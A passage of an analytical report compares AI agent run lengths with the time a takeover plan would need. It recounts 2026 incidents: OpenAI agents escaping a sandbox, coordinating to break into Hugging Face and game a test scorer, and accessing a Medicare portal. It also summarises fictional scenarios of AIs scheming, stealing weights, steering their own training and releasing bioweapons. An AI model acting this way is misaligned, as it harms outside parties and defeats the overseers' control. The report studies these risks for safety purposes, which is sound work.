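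Most companies could afford that for one agent, but a month at the rate of the Bun port, which used up to 64 agents at a time, would cost about $450,000. Waiting costs little, because a provider that charges by the token charges nothing while the agent is idle. A goal that needs an hour of work a day would cost $170 to $930 a month at the hourly rates in the table. Money therefore limits how much work agents can do in a month more than how many months a goal can last.

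### How long a model stays available

An agent can also outlast the model it runs on. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT on 14 October, which would limit any run on that model in ChatGPT to 174 days. OpenAI did not plan to withdraw the model from its API on that date, so developers could keep agents running on it for longer.

People often replace a model before its provider withdraws it. Anthropic chose to move Claudius to a newer model to see whether a smarter one would run the shop better. AI Village removed Grok 4 because it could not use the Village's tools, and o3 after it had spread false information among the other agents for months. Agents removed this way can return later with their memories intact. Other agents have left the Village because a company shut down their models.

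The limit doesn't apply to models that anyone can download. Luo ran the simulated apartment on a personal graphics card with a freely available model, which its developer can't switch off.

Unlike compaction or a reset, switching to a new model can remove a dangerous aim that is in the weights, if the new model does not share it. If the aim exists only in notes, the new model may refuse to pursue it or may report it.

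## How long unsanctioned agent activity lasted in the incidents of 2026

In most of the cases described so far, someone wanted the agents to keep working. In several incidents in 2026, however, OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions for hours or days. In the best-documented case, the agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, and none of the incidents was an attempt to take power. The dates of the incidents give some idea of how long unsanctioned activity can last before anyone stops it.

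Three durations are easy to confuse: how long one agent acted, how long a group of agents kept the activity going, and how long the company took to notice.

### An hour of persistence

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. In one internal test, the model attempted the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask for a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment, where earlier models had given up, and then made the submission.

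The unwanted action took about an hour. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

OpenAI doesn't give the length of the whole run. It says that long-running models in general may act over "hours, days, or even weeks", so checking each action separately no longer reveals what a model is working towards. But it doesn't give a length of days or weeks for any of its examples.

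OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and trained them to do better. It paused access to the new model, added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. It published that assessment on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence that other agents it was testing without its usual safeguards had broken into another company.

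### The break-in at Hugging Face

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw cannot be used to break in. Many agents given those tasks looked for another way to get a passing score.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two of the three investigators work at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the work. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face,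 mostly to try to learn how the test scored them.

OpenAI released its own technical report on the same day in August. Together, the two investigations give this timeline, in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first agents in the investigators' dataset start |
| 8 July, by 17:00 | Agents leave messages for one another; the main board follows at about 23:00 |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds exposed login credentials of Hugging Face users |
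| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI points to suspicious activity in its own systems |
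| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

The intrusion lasted between 44 and 67 hours, depending on when it ended on 13 July. The group's wider effort to fool the scorer lasted nearly five days.

The agents spent much of that effort on a check that OpenAI had not set up. They had worked out the answers the test required within hours and could have submitted them and passed, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. Their coordination kept them working for days but did not correct the mistake.

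### How long single agents lasted

Wijk and colleagues write that many of the agents ran for multiple days. OpenAI redacted the exact budgets, but their account gives minimum figures for three agents.

The agent that found the exposed credentials also obtained the first internal data, about 19 hours later. The agent that started the main board worked for at least 25 hours. It had been active for at least seven hours before its first message and was still trying out other agents' techniques 18 hours after it. Its successor, which coordinated hundreds of agents, lasted at least 44 hours. It joined the board at about 08:30 on 9 July and was still assigning work after the intrusion began on 11 July.

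Investigators had to reconstruct some of the times behind these figures. The figures also don't show how long the agents could have continued. Many of the agents stopped on 12 July. None of those seems to have expected a common deadline, and Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them.

On the strict reading, even the 44-hour agent was probably a chain of several instances, because the transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, more than a typical context window holds.

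Some agents' computing environments were also reset, which returned the agents' memory to an earlier state but left their messages on the board. One agent reasoned about messages it had written but did not remember sending. Such a reset works like a fork in which one branch disappears. The surviving agent has an unbroken history that leaves out things it did.

### How the group outlasted its members

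Eleven agents stood out as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all had stopped by early on 12 July. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents were still taking new steps inside Hugging Face nearly a day later. By then the board held shared credentials, tools and results, which the remaining agents could use without the agents that had produced them.

Some agents prepared for their runs to end. About ten hours after the main board began, the agent that started it learned that a newcomer had the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. Other agents with little budget left volunteered for risky experiments that might end their runs but would teach the rest something. A few left behind programs that reported to the board after the agents' runs had ended.

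Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. If so, how long a single agent runs is a poor guide to what a group can do. The investigators also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

The board stayed in use after the intrusion, with entries up to 19 July. Agents that arrived after 13 July copied some of the earlier agents' habits. On 19 July, agents based on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the same server. But these agents were working on a separate test, so a single run of nearly five days fits the loose reading better than one of 11 days.

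OpenAI had already wiped an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the server that agents had been using to exchange messages. The next agents started on the evening of 7 July and were leaving each other messages again within 20 hours. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of them had trained while such a board existed, so training may have preserved the habit after the old messages were deleted. But agents had invented the first board in May without any known example to follow, so the new ones could have reinvented it too.

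### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in nine days after it began and about a week after it ended. Hugging Face had noticed the break-in much sooner, since it cut the agents off on the third day. The alert of 19 July that led to OpenAI's discovery was about different activity, inside OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role through this request, because the credentials had already been revoked.

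Agents can also keep running after an alert. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began shutting down the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents took control of a server and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Three minutes before the shutdown began, they solved a task in the test using the kind of attack the test intended.

In June, the gap between alert and response was longer. Agents gained administrator access to the message-board server on the evening of 26 June, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second investigation began only after the agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage on 4 July, and it found the compromise on 5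 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts such episodes among several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

Agents posted their first message to a board on a shared server on 12 May, and an internal team saw agents using the board around 26 May. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board, or how much it mattered, in early July. Responders disabled the last of the boards on 20 July, about eight weeks after the internal team first saw agents using one.

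Two other incidents stretched over weeks. OpenAI agents posted on a dormant German wiki between May and July, over at least a month, though the individual agents may each have run for much less time. On 18 June, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the government on 10 September.

| Incident | One agent | Group | Until OpenAI noticed |
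|---|---|---|---|
| Contest submission | About an hour on the unwanted action | – | – |
| Administrator access, 26 June to 5 July | – | Just under 9 days | About a day to the first alert, 9 days to find the compromise |
| Hugging Face, July | At least 44 hours | 2 to 3 days for the intrusion, nearly 5 for the wider effort | 9 days |
| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | – | At least 5.5 hours | Alert on the same day |
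| German wiki | – | May to July | – |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | – | – | At least 44 days |

The agents on the board made little effort to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely and only weakly about escaping human notice. The agents' messages, written in abbreviated English, were on OpenAI's own server for almost 11 days before the alert. However, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

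Delays this long may become less common, because OpenAI now plans to monitor agents' written reasoning and define which behaviour its staff must escalate. Clear escalation rules would have mattered most on 27 June, when the monitoring worked but the staff on call let the run continue. If an agent's plan lasted months, people would also have many more chances to discover it.

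## How long a takeover-scale plan would take

A takeover-scale plan is one that would end with AI systems holding power that people cannot take back. No AI system has carried one out, so the only durations come from written scenarios. Two scenarios from 2025 give enough dates to measure the time from the first hostile intent to *decisive advantage*, the point after which people can no longer regain control. That time is about four months in one scenario and about three years in the other. Both involve AI systems far more capable than today's.

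### Durations in published scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. In September 2027 its model Agent-4 understands that its aims differ from the company's and is willing to scheme against it. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Researchers find signs of this that month, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. By December Agent-5 is advising senior politicians and military leaders, and *AI 2027* describes that month as "probably the last month" in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control.

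In the story's "race" ending, the killing comes two and a half years later. In the meantime, the American and Chinese AI systems persuade their governments to build robot factories, then merge into a single system, Consensus-1. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them, and most people die within hours. Consensus-1 could have acted earlier but waits because more power makes success more certain.

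*AI 2027* says the AI progress it describes for that year could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. If the same factor applied to the four months between intent and decisive advantage, that period could last anywhere from about three and a half weeks to 20 months. The starting year matters less. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same organisation, the AI Futures Project, says many of the same dynamics would play out similarly in 2030 or 2035.

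Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a slower story, summarized here from SuperSummary's study guide. A company runs its new model, Sable, on mathematical problems for 16 hours, during which it decides to escape. Days later, corporate customers are using it. Sable steals a copy of its own weights and secretly replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, which the company releases to the public. It spends two months gathering money and helpers. Three months later, its main concern is rival AI systems, and it designs a virus that gives people cancer about a month after a mild infection. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to rebuild itself as a superintelligence.

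The story does not specify when Sable gains a decisive advantage. People have clearly lost by the time Sable becomes superintelligent, but they may have lost much earlier, when the deaths leave so many jobs unfilled that people stop resisting AI automation. That earlier point comes at least 11 months after Sable's release.

In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they deliberately chose an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They consider it entirely plausible that Sable could have reached superintelligence easily if the company had told it to improve itself. That would have removed most of the story's three years, but they don't say how long the shorter version would take.

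Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, describes the stages of a takeover but gives no dates for them. The AI systems first need an "AI headquarters", meaning property and servers that people cannot easily shut down. They could get it by recruiting human allies or by making a company's servers appear to be doing normal work. They then build up money, weapons and robots until they can go on the offensive. Karnofsky also estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, but this describes how many AI workers there could be, not how long they would need.

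The sceptics doubt different parts of these stories. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, expects AI to improve more slowly than these stories assume. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Shah thinks an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, is likely at some point. But Shah expects it to take years, not months, because the first automated researchers will probably be expensive and inefficient. He also points out that chip designers' move from hand-drawn circuits to design software did not set off explosive growth. *AI 2027* puts nine months between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence, a stretch that alone would take years if Shah is right.

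*My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that a world with such advanced technology would also have far better defences, so a biological attack would be much less certain to succeed. An AI that expected good defences might need to prepare for longer, or might never get a chance to attack.

| Account | Preparation, before any attack | Execution | First hostile intent to decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
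| *AI 2027*, race ending | Just under 3 years | No figure for the silent infection, then hours | About 4 months |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's story, from SuperSummary | At least 5 months | About 2.5 years, until superintelligence | About 3 years at most |
| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Shah's view, as summarised by Wiblin | Years for the intelligence explosion alone | No figure | No figure |

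The two dated scenarios time the attack differently. In *AI 2027* the AI attacks after it has already won, whereas Sable attacks early to weaken people who could still stop it.

The last column matters most here, as an exchange about human extinction shows. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, writes in Scientific American that his team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in control would have billions of years to do it. If so, the difficulty of reaching the last survivors is a poor guide to how long people have to prevent a takeover, because they can stop the plan only before the AI has a decisive advantage.

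### Work and waiting

Part of any takeover-scale plan is thinking and digital work, such as writing programs, breaking into computers or composing messages. Faster agents shorten this part, and so do more agents if they can divide the work. The rest is waiting for things that happen at their own pace, such as building a factory, shipping goods, running an experiment or getting a committee's decision.

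The scenario *AI 2027* illustrates how little it may help to add more agents. In September 2027, its fictional company OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. That is nominally the labour of 15 million people, but the company's algorithm research goes only about 50 times as fast as it would without AI, because the copies share limited computing power for their experiments.

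Factories are slower still. *AI 2027* puts the doubling time of a fully robotic economy at about a year in 2028. At that rate, growing a thousandfold would take ten doublings, or about ten years. The report forecasts that the pace will increase, and notes that some plants and insects double in weeks. Better technology can therefore shorten the wait, but someone has to build it first. In the Sable story, the superintelligence needs only about a week to develop its first molecular factories, partly because parts that small travel almost no distance and many experiments can run at once.

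Human decisions delay both plans. Agent-5 gains authority gradually as officials come to trust it, and its new medicines have to wait for approval from the US drug regulator. Sable cannot spread until the company decides to release it.

A simple sum puts the two parts together:

$$T = \frac{W}{s \times p} + D$$

Here *T* is the length of the plan, *W* is the human task length of the digital work, and *s* is one agent's speed ratio. *Effective parallelism*, *p*, is how many times faster the group finishes than one agent would, and it is usually smaller than the number of agents. *D* is the unavoidable waiting that cannot overlap with the work. When two waits happen at the same time, only the longer one counts toward *D*.

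A hypothetical plan needs 400,000 hours of digital work, about what 200 people do in a year. If each agent works ten times as fast as a person, and several hundred agents together work 50 times as fast as one, the work takes 800 hours, or 33 days around the clock. The plan also needs a permit, which officials take 30 days to grant, and then a factory, which takes 150 days to build.

| Invented plan | Digital work | Waiting | Total |
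|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 33 days | 180 days | 213 days |
| Agents twice as fast | 17 days | 180 days | 197 days |
| Ten times the effective parallelism | 3 days | 180 days | 183 days |
| Waiting cut in half | 33 days | 90 days | 123 days |

Even infinitely fast agents would need 180 days, because that time is spent waiting. Speed matters much more for a plan that needs no factory or permit. With only five days of waiting, the same work would take 38 days in total, or 22 if the agents were twice as fast.

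An AI that thinks fast enough would therefore have a strong reason to look for routes with little waiting. The published scenarios assume that thinking takes almost no time. In the first half of 2028, a century passes inside the Agent-5 collective. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's estimate that a person would need 14,000 years to think as many words as Sable thinks vectors in its 16-hour run. In both stories, nearly all the remaining years go to building things, waiting for people or waiting by choice.

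The sum leaves out that last kind of delay. Karnofsky's AI systems mostly behave well while people give them more work and power, and Consensus-1 similarly gets stronger each month. Delay helps an AI only until someone finds out, and OpenAI noticed some of the unsanctioned activity of 2026 within days or weeks.

No agent has to be active for the whole plan either. In the invented example, agents work for only 33 of the 213 days, and scheduled wake-ups could cover the other 180.

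### Must the plan fit in one run?

An aim that exists only in the working memory of one agent instance ends when that instance does, so a three-year plan would need an instance that runs for three years. On this view, short runs are themselves a safeguard against such plans.

The Sable story begins with this problem. Sable forms its plan in a single run that the company will end the next morning. It knows that the company will then train it further on its solutions using gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights. While working on the mathematics, it keeps repeating the thoughts it wants later versions to have, so that training will strengthen them. This means the first run has to cover only 16 hours of the three-year plan.

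In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, people keep AI scarce, and a single system breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself. The first system's run has to last only until the copies have taken over its work, provided that later handovers succeed too.

An agent's aim can continue beyond one instance through notes, training, or copies that already share it. Each of these routes can fail. Notes are the easiest, and a chain of instances working from them counts as one run on the loose reading of "run". But overseers can break the chain, as can a later instance that refuses to continue.

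Passing on an aim through training is harder to detect, but it is also more difficult. Agent-4 has to learn how to make another AI share its aims, which human researchers in the story have failed to do. It has 300,000 copies to work on this problem, which *AI 2027* calls difficult. Sable cannot fully solve the problem at first. It finds that further training would change its own fundamental goals, so it puts off making itself much smarter, which is one reason Sable's story takes three years. The aim can also change when it is passed on. Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the aims of its American and Chinese predecessors.

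Copies that share an aim only need to hand over the details of the plan. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because that happens to them constantly in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence. The lifetime of one instance therefore hardly matters to such a group.

That requires thousands of copies to agree for years, which is a strong assumption. Karnofsky states it at the start of his essay because he wants to discuss whether an attack could succeed before asking why one might happen. In the Sable story, the altered training prepares the copies to cooperate, and they do so for three years. Copies of one model start with the same weights, but they work for different users and build up different histories, which could lead them to disagree.

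Small failure rates compound over a long chain of handovers. Suppose one instance passes an aim to the next every day for three years, or about 1,100 times. If each handover has a 99.9% chance of preserving the aim, the aim has about a one-in-three chance of surviving to the end. At 99%, the chance is about one in 60,000. Several chains that can correct each other would improve the odds. Storing the aim in the weights would too, because a bad handover note could then lose only part of the plan, not the aim itself.

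A long plan therefore depends more on an aim that survives many handovers between instances than on one instance that runs for a long time. Such an aim would last longest in the model's weights, so it matters whether training is likely to put one there.

### Shah's argument from the length of training

Shah thinks current training is more likely to produce short-term aims. His interview with Wiblin dates from December 2025 and came out in June 2026. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Wiblin raises the concern that people will accidentally teach AI systems to deceive by giving them inaccurate feedback. He says Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI describes this concern best.

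Shah agrees that this could easily happen and may even be likely. But he points out that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a high score in an episode, which is one attempt at a task. He expects companies to train on episodes of "a week or a month at most", not a year. A model trained this way would learn to cheat for a high score within that week or month.

Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any long-term goal, which is why researchers call them convergent instrumental subgoals. But seizing world power would be a very roundabout way for a model to get a good score within a few days. Shah therefore thinks that a goal ambitious enough to motivate a takeover would have to extend much further into the future than the training episodes do.

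The shorter limit of "a week at most" comes from Wiblin's written summary of the episode. The choice of limit affects how far an AI's aim would have to extend beyond the length of a training episode. A three-year plan is about 156 times as long as a one-week training episode and 36 times as long as a one-month one. The four months in *AI 2027* are only about four times as long as a one-month training episode.

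Shah's argument would be somewhat weaker if plans became shorter. An AI that could take over in three weeks could in principle do so within a single month-long episode. He also concedes that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. He knows of no argument that rules this out, but he doesn't think people should expect it by default.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits his prediction fairly well, since the agents were trying to get a passing score rather than power. But it also shows that agents with short-term goals can do serious damage.

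Shah's figures may already be out of date, because OpenAI now describes models that may keep acting for weeks. If OpenAI also trains its models on episodes that last several weeks, they could learn to plan that far ahead.

However, OpenAI was describing how long models act in use, which can be very different from the length of a training episode. A model trained only on one-day tasks can still work for weeks if a harness compacts its history and prompts it to continue. A company could also train a model on month-long episodes and sell it mainly for jobs of a few minutes. OpenAI doesn't give the length of its training episodes, and even episodes of several weeks would be compatible with Shah's "a month at most".

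Longer episodes would not automatically produce aims that reach beyond them. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith says that training never directly rewards a model for caring about what happens after the episode, and penalises it whenever that concern leads it to give up some of its score. A model that deliberately seeks high scores to protect its aims would avoid this penalty. All of this is true whether an episode lasts five minutes or a year, but Carlsmith still thinks episode length matters. He also discusses the possibility that developers could use short episodes to create a model that deliberately works towards long-term goals. A company that wanted an agent to run a business for years might do this, because it could not wait years for each score.

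Calendar time may also be the wrong measure. An agent that works four times as fast as a person can do 672 hours of human work in a week, which is about four months of full-time work. A week-long episode could therefore teach it to plan a project of that size, as long as the project involved little waiting. It would learn less about patience, since nothing in the episode could take more than a week to produce results. If how far ahead an agent aims depends on the number of steps rather than the number of days, Shah's limit rules out less than it seems to.

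MIRI, a research institute that considers human extinction the default outcome if current AI development continues, argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. On that view, companies cannot train agents for longer projects without also making them more persistent in pursuing goals. But an agent can pursue an assigned goal very persistently and still stop when the project is finished, so the argument doesn't settle whether its aims would last after the project ends.

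*AI 2027* describes how training on tasks that end could give a model an aim with no end date. Acquiring information, accumulating resources and impressing people help with many different tasks. At first the model does these things to complete its assigned task. Working out each time how they serve the task takes effort, so training gradually removes that step, and the model ends up seeking information and resources for their own sake. This habit has no deadline, even if every episode that formed it lasted less than a week. *AI 2027* presents this as a best guess about how such models would develop. If it is correct, short training episodes would not prevent long-term power-seeking.

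## When run length might reach the length of a plan

In the two dated takeover scenarios, about four months and about three years pass between the first hostile intent and decisive advantage. The longest successful agent run so far lasted 11 days, and in Jellyfish Research's data only one coding turn in a thousand exceeded 94 minutes. If the record kept growing at its recent pace, a one-year run could start in late 2027 or spring 2028. Starting from ordinary turns, the same calculation gives 2029 or 2030. These dates are simple extrapolations rather than forecasts, because the growth rates come from a handful of figures.

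### Two growth rates and the dates they give

When a length doubles at regular intervals, the wait until it reaches a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go:

$$t = T_d \times \log_2\left(\frac{L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{now}}}\right)$$

Here *t* is the waiting time, *T*<sub>d</sub> is the doubling time and *L* is run length. Growing from one day to eight takes three doublings, or 300 days if each doubling takes 100 days.

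In the usage study by Anthropic, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from about 25 minutes in late September 2025 to about 45 in early January 2026, roughly 100 days later:

$$T_d = \frac{100}{\log_2(45/25)} = \frac{100}{0.85} \approx 118\ \text{days}$$

The record runs grew faster. Anthropic announced Rakuten's seven-hour run on 22 May 2025, and the Fermat project finished on 17 August 2026, 452 days later, after 11 days (264 hours) of work:

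$$T_d = \frac{452}{\log_2(264/7)} = \frac{452}{5.24} \approx 86\ \text{days}$$

The Fermat project used dozens of agents, but nobody has reported how many ran at Rakuten. If only one did, part of this growth in run length comes from adding agents rather than from individual agents running longer.

The table applies both doubling times to the 94 minutes of late April 2026 and to the 11 days of August 2026. In each range, the earlier date assumes that run length doubles every 86 days, and the later date assumes that it doubles every 118 days.

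| Target | Doublings from 94 minutes | Date | Doublings from 11 days | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 8.8 | May 2028 to March 2029 | 1.4 | December 2026 to February 2027 |
| Three months | 10.4 | October 2028 to September 2029 | 3.0 | May to August 2027 |
| One year | 12.4 | April 2029 to May 2030 | 5.1 | October 2027 to April 2028 |
| Three years | 14.0 | August 2029 to November 2030 | 6.6 | March to October 2028 |

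The projected dates depend more on the starting run length than on the growth rate. Eleven days is 169 times as long as 94 minutes, a gap of 7.4 doublings, which take 21 to 29 months. Starting from MirrorCode's 19-day run instead of 11 days would bring the dates forward by another two to three months, but that run probably failed.

For the longest targets, these dates can only be when a run starts. A three-year run that ended in March 2028 would have had to begin in March 2025, two months before the seven-hour run at Rakuten. If these are starting dates, the first year-long run would end between October 2028 and April 2029, and the first three-year run would end in 2031.

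The record for finished runs cannot follow an exponential curve indefinitely, because it cannot grow by more than one day per day. With a doubling time of 86 days, the curve reaches that speed at a run length of 124 days (86 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). With a doubling time of 118 days, it reaches it at 170 days. Once runs are longer than about four to six months, the record must fall behind the curve, however good the agents are.

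### How well the growth rates hold up

Each growth rate is calculated from two points, and other reasonable choices of points give quite different results. Anthropic's 99.9th percentile peaked in early January, but the same study, published in mid-February, also gives a value of about 42 minutes. If that was the February level, the doubling time since September was about 190 days, and the projected date for a year-long turn at the 99.9th percentile moves from 2030 at the latest to late 2032. The AI newsletter Latent Space describes a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, so February may have been a temporary low.

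The record series is just as sensitive. The Bun port had already taken 11 days in May 2026, and ending the series there cuts the doubling time to 68 days. But the record did not grow between May and August.

Exponential growth in run length is itself an assumption. METR compared several curves for its time horizons, for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. There are too few record runs to make the same comparison. A straight line through the Rakuten and Fermat runs would put the first year-long run in 2067. The 30-hour run of September 2025 is closer to the exponential, which gives 20 hours for that date, than to the straight line, which gives 81. The Bun port fits the straight line better, since the straight line gives almost nine days and the exponential gives five.

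Differences in how studies define run length can also look like growth. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex use, removes gaps of more than 30 minutes and excludes turns that run as part of a batch script. Jellyfish keeps idle gaps and cannot separate out scripted runs. An hour that a Codex agent spent waiting for a test would therefore count only in the Jellyfish data. A trend that combined figures from both would partly reflect the change of method.

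No record series exists for single instances on the strict reading, so the dates in the table apply only to the loose reading.

### What could change the pace

Faster models would delay these dates, because gains in speed offset part of the growth in task length. If run length doubled only every six months, turns at the 99.9th percentile would reach a year in mid-2032.

AI research may be speeding up, which could move the dates the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work by METR researchers inside the company. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, their best guess is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attribute about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders cannot properly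 check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

This evidence makes a constant doubling time harder to defend, though none of it measures run length. If the first doubling took 118 days and each one after that took 10% less time than the one before, a year-long turn would arrive in September 2028 instead of May 2030.

The METR assessment also led several forecasters to expect dangerous AI sooner. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier,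 and says most people in the AI safety community think such extreme risks are a few years away. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than 50% chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by the end of 2027.

These warnings are about how capable AI will be, not how long an agent will run. A more capable AI might need less time to carry out its plan, or might pass the plan from one instance to another, so a takeover could happen before the dates in the table.

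Developers could also slow the growth on purpose. OpenAI has already paused access to one long-running model. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

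Run length could keep growing during a training pause, because users could still give existing models longer jobs and developers could still improve harnesses. A limit on session length, or a monitor that pauses suspicious sessions, would shorten runs without a pause in training.

### Lasting long enough and doing the work

People partly choose how long an agent runs. A developer could take the loop that Cloos and colleagues used for 30 hours and leave it running for a year. At the hourly rates of recent projects, that would cost perhaps $50,000 to $260,000 for one agent. So on the loose reading, someone could already have started a year-long run. Holloran's scheduled agents have been working for five months, though in short sessions.

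An agent can run that long without doing useful work the whole time. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on jobs that span weeks of replayed events, such as delivering a daily digest. In one run, an agent based on Claude Haiku could choose when to sleep and wake. It worked normally for the first week, slept for the next three and then tried to deliver the remaining digests. Measured only by duration, its run lasted the whole month.

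Bad choices at the start also tended to persist. Agents often picked a sleep interval on the first day and hardly changed it. In one run, an agent using the model Qwen-3.7-plus woke only every 12 hours and scored 5.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false items. Runs in which it woke every six hours scored 38. Another Qwen agent's harness woke it on schedule, but the agent did nothing each time. Feedback during the run fixed some of these problems, so having a person or program check the work may help more than a longer run.

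People also stop paying for runs that accomplish little. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* says the lab's staff liked the agent's engineering and creative thinking but were "not impressed enough to let it run longer than 24 hours". In that time, the agent made 1,129 tool calls and read 320.7 million tokens of prompts, but earned no revenue.

Longer runs can also cost more than they are worth. For its test on training a small language model, METR calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, the person is cheaper. The Decoder reports horizons between $0 and $3,300 for the six models. Running an agent continuously for a month costs at least about $4,000 before any experiments, so there would be no financial reason to let those models work on this task that long, though newer models may do better.

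### Forecasts of human task length

Most published forecasts are about the difficulty of the tasks agents will be able to complete. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that if the trend holds, AI systems could handle tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. In September, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers that mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

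Neither forecast requires faster growth than METR has recently measured. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports, a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would grow to one working month (160 hours) in April 2027 and three working months in October 2027.

Older trends give much later dates. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* uses a seven-month doubling time to predict day-long tasks by 2028 and year-long ones by 2034. Models have already passed the day-long mark. Starting from a 40-hour week in September 2026, even doubling every seven months would lead to a 2,000-hour working year around the end of 2029.

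Another forecast also turned out low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* records a median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40, made when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within three months, and the working week reported in November matches the 80th percentile. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks. In the January version of its tests, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest.

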